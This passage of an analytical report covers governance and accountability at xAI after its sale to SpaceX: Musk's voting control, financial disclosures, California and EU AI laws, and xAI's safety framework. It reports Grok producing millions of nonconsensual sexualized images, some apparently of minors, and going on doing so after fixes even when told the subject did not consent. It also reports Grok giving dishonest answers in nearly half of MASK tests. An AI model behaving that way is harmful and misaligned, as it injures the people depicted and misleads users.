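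Both companies have since confirmed the committees in filings. SpaceX's committee is evaluating a combination, while Tesla described its own committee's task more loosely as "deepening" the relationship, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026) reported that, as of 8 November, the companies had not agreed on terms and SpaceX's committee had not reached a decision.

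Musk has a conflict of interest because he owned about 20% of Tesla in November 2025 and about 45% of SpaceX this October. Every dollar that the merger price moved from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's would cost him about 20 cents and bring him about 45 cents. Tesla's outside shareholders therefore have the most reason to want a tough committee.

A special committee can check Musk by refusing a deal or holding out for a better price. But SpaceX's committee members owe their seats to Musk's votes, and he can remove them. He would probably hesitate to do so during a negotiation, because removing them would give a plaintiff evidence of bad faith. Texas law lets SpaceX ask a court at the outset to rule that the committee's members are independent. Anyone challenging that ruling later would need new facts.

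### Is founder control a good idea?

Some of the largest American pension investors objected to SpaceX's combination of governance rules before it went public. In a letter of 13 May 2026, the California public pension fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State called it "the most management-favorable governance structure ever brought to the U.S. markets" at such a scale. Ten-vote shares are common among technology companies, but SpaceX also limits shareholder lawsuits and proposals, so shareholders who cannot outvote Musk also have trouble suing him.

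Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, defend shares that carry ten votes each. Critics usually warn of a growing "wedge" between a founder's votes and the money the founder has at stake. Sonnenfeld and Tian reply that the classic work on the subject, by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means in 1932, was instead about companies with so many small shareholders that hired managers with no stake of their own could do as they liked. They argue that a founder with a large holding solves that problem, and they point to Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and to Alphabet's founders as people who used extra votes well.

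The argument fits Musk reasonably well today, because he owns about 45% of the equity and so bears almost half of any loss he causes. It would fit much less well if he sold down to 12%, or to the few percent that would still let him choose most of the board. Class B shares also keep their ten votes when they pass to family members or into certain trusts, so control could pass to heirs who did not build the company, and confidence in an exceptional founder is not a reason to trust them.

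In January 2024, Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. He wanted enough to be influential, "but not so much that I can't be overturned". At SpaceX, which now develops Grok, he has more than three times that share, and the other shareholders cannot overturn him.

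## What must the company disclose, and who outside it can hold it to account?

Shareholders cannot outvote Musk, so holding the company to account falls largely to outsiders, who need information to do so. They got very little of it officially while xAI was private. SpaceX now publishes detailed accounts, but these cover its finances far better than the safety of Grok.

### Before the listing

xAI Holdings published no accounts, so outsiders pieced together information about it from documents produced for other purposes. The Nevada register showed that its benefit corporation status had ended, court papers showed which subsidiary owned which, and Tesla's disclosures to shareholders showed that Tesla had invested in it.

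Some of xAI's finances became public through leaks. In June 2025, while xAI was raising money from lenders, Bloomberg reported that it was burning through about $1 billion a month. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that xAI had revenue of $107 million and a net loss of $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Nobody outside the company could check these figures at the time. The first is roughly consistent with SpaceX's later accounts, which show that the AI business spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025.

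### What SpaceX has revealed about the AI business

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the 3 June version of its prospectus, reports separate results for Space, Connectivity (mostly Starlink) and AI. The AI segment includes X.

| Period | AI operating loss | AI capital spending | AI share of SpaceX's capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.0 billion | $0.5 billion | 10% |
| 2024 | $1.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 50% |
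| 2025 | $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion | 61% |
| January–March 2026 | $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion | 76% |

The 2023 loss probably came mostly from X, because xAI was only a few months old. In 2025 the rest of SpaceX made an operating profit of $3.8 billion, but the AI segment's losses left the whole company with a loss of $2.6 billion.

SpaceX's AI revenue was $3.2 billion in 2025, according to a summary on daily.dev. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) gives $2.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives $7.56 billion for the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier. SpaceX also made its first operating profit as a listed company that quarter.

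Little of this growth may have come from people paying for Grok. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, also credits computing leases, the acquisition of the coding company Cursor, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. Anthropic, a direct competitor, agreed in May 2026 to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for three years, although either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice.

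SpaceX does not break down its AI segment's revenue far enough to show how much comes from xAI itself. PitchBook's *2026年二季度SpaceX更新* (2026), an analyst's note on the prospectus, criticizes the filing for giving no separate figures for Grok subscriptions, X subscriptions or sales to software developers, and calls the AI segment "effectively a black box". If the revenue figure leaked in January left out X, as seems likely, xAI itself brought in only about an eighth of the segment's $813 million in the third quarter of 2025.

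The prospectus also showed that SpaceX took out a $20 billion bank loan in March 2026 and used $18.9 billion of it to pay off the debts of xAI and X, including $1.2 billion in early repayment penalties. Some of xAI's notes had carried 12.5% interest. PitchBook puts the rate on the new loan at 4.58% and the implied rate on the equipment leases from Gracias's firm Valor at 8.3%. The leases run longer than the loan, so some of the difference between those two rates is normal.

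SEC rules also required SpaceX to list its dealings with Musk's other companies. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026, most of it for Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries. xAI also rents a property from a company Musk owns, and paid about $2 million in rent in 2025.

SpaceX wrote that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode present "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It disclosed class actions over sexualized images, and investigations into them in several countries. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was asking xAI and other companies how they test chatbots that act as companions to children. SpaceX also faced a copyright suit over training data and legal challenges to the gas turbines that power its data centers in Southaven, Mississippi.

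Such warnings also protect SpaceX, because investors who were told of a risk cannot easily claim later that the company hid it. SpaceX cautions that the past events it mentions are only examples, so the warnings are not a full record of what has gone wrong.

By August 2026 SpaceX had set aside $354 million for litigation losses that it considered probable, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). An AI-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), put the amount at more than $500 million in May and linked it to Grok's explicit images. That link is doubtful, because Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, also lists privacy, patent and content-moderation cases. Either amount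 is small for this company. Fortune (2026) reports AI capital spending of $15.8 billion in the second quarter, which is about $354 million every two days.

### Why investors' disclosure leaves out safety

US securities law focuses on what investors need to know. A fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company must disclose a material fact only if a specific rule requires it or if omitting it would make another statement misleading.

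Suppose Grok gave usable instructions for a chemical weapon in an internal test, engineers fixed the problem before release, no customer left and nobody sued. SpaceX could reasonably decide that investors did not need to know, although a safety regulator would want to know. SpaceX also has no general duty to publish its test results, explain why it released a model or name the person who approved it.

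Joining SpaceX probably made this worse. A $50 million loss would have been about 1.6% of the AI segment's revenue in 2025, but less than 0.3% of SpaceX's. An AI incident now has to be several times larger before it matters to the typical shareholder.

### Laws that apply whatever the corporate form

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which xAI very probably did with Grok 4. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. xAI alone may have fallen short of that in 2025, but the law adds the revenue of companies under the same control, and X's revenue puts the total well over the line. Such a developer must:

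- publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators
- report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury
- regularly send that office a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models.

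The public sees only the framework and the model reports, and the company may remove trade secrets from both. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. The law's requirements had been in effect for five months when SpaceX described it in its prospectus as "emerging legislation" that "may impose requirements".

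SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so millions of sexualized images would not normally count.

Since the same date, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the data's sources and rough size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. xAI sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. In *xAI v. Bonta*, it argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

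The trade-secret argument has some force, because a competitor could learn something from a detailed list of datasets. But the statute requires only a "high-level summary", and a company can describe its sources in general terms without revealing its trade secrets. xAI's strongest argument is that it remains unclear how much detail is enough.

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. The developer must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also carry out safety evaluations and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. xAI released Grok 4 a few weeks earlier, so it has until August 2027 to make that model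 comply, but new models have no grace period.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, and must show in some other way that it meets the copyright and transparency rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

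### What the company publishes about safety

xAI published a risk management framework in August 2025 and a new version on 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect. The August version set numerical limits for releasing a model. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests in xAI's tests. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true.

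xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 43% on that measure and that Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, scored 49% in its reasoning mode, so both passed. A limit that lets a model be dishonest in almost half of the tests is very weak, though xAI deserves some credit for publishing a number that anyone can criticize.

xAI was also late with its safety information. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the accompanying model card, a short report on the model's safety tests, about six weeks later. SB 53 now requires the report by the day of release.

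Outside ratings of xAI from December 2025 were poor. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which covers governance as well as safety practices, gave it a D overall but ranked it fourth of eight developers. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only what companies disclose, gave it 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest of 13 companies. Both ratings describe the private xAI Holdings, before SB 53 took effect and before the sale to SpaceX.

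### The Grok images

Consumer groups asked for an investigation of Grok's "Spicy" mode in August 2025. In late December, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photos that others had posted, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Letter to X re Nudify Apps* (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026) cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

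| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | Reuters reports that Grok has made images of minors in minimal clothing |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X says Grok will no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing; California's attorney general opens an investigation |
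| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 2 February | SpaceX completes its purchase of xAI |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission opens an inquiry |

X at first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. About two weeks later, X changed the product. By then, regulators in India, Canada, the UK and Europe had begun to act, according to *Grok CSAM Enforcement Letter* (Winters, 2026), which urged American officials to do the same.

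The national blocks were the fastest official sanction. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access without waiting for a court case or an investigation, and restored it within weeks, after the company promised safeguards. SpaceX later acknowledged that it had lost access to some markets over such matters. The timing suggests that the blocks and investigations pushed X to act, but press coverage was also very negative, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

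After the changes, Grok's public posts on X became much tamer, but the chatbot still produced sexualized images of real people. Reuters reporters tested it later in January with photos of themselves and colleagues, and got such images from 45 of 55 prompts in one round and 29 of 43 in the next. They had often told it that the person in the photo did not consent.

Formal penalties take much longer. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation on 14 October, nine months after opening it. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ten percent of the AI segment's 2025 revenue would be about $320 million. If Ofcom could hold the parent liable and count all of SpaceX's revenue, the ceiling would be about $1.9 billion. SpaceX could pay either sum. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September.

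In September 2026 Ofcom also warned technology companies across the industry that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Companies that X depends on could have acted faster than any regulator. Apple and Google can remove an app that breaks their rules, and three US senators asked them to on 9 January. Both X and Grok stayed in the stores, though Apple and Google may have applied pressure in private. Payment processors do not appear to have cut X off. The US government matters even more, because federal agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 and can cancel contracts at will. But on 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would start using Grok.

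Neither xAI's directors nor its shareholders appear to have intervened publicly. xAI's investors could not easily sell their shares. SpaceX's board agreed to buy the company while investigations were open on two continents. Shareholders who object today can sell, but Musk's votes and limits on lawsuits leave them few other options.

Foreign governments may have gained leverage from the merger. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets over alleged violations by X, even though SpaceX did not yet own X. Starlink now operates in 164 countries and other markets, many of which require a license. When Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in April, it was unclear whether a ban over Grok's images could shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). That uncertainty gives SpaceX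 a reason to take such threats seriously.

Outsiders could act on the images because Grok posted them publicly. They still do not know what tests xAI ran before it let users edit other people's photos, whether anyone inside objected, or who approved the feature. The FTC and the Irish regulator can demand internal documents but do not have to publish them. If a model failed dangerously inside the company without producing anything the public could see, outsiders would depend on a whistleblower or on SpaceX's own confidential report to California.
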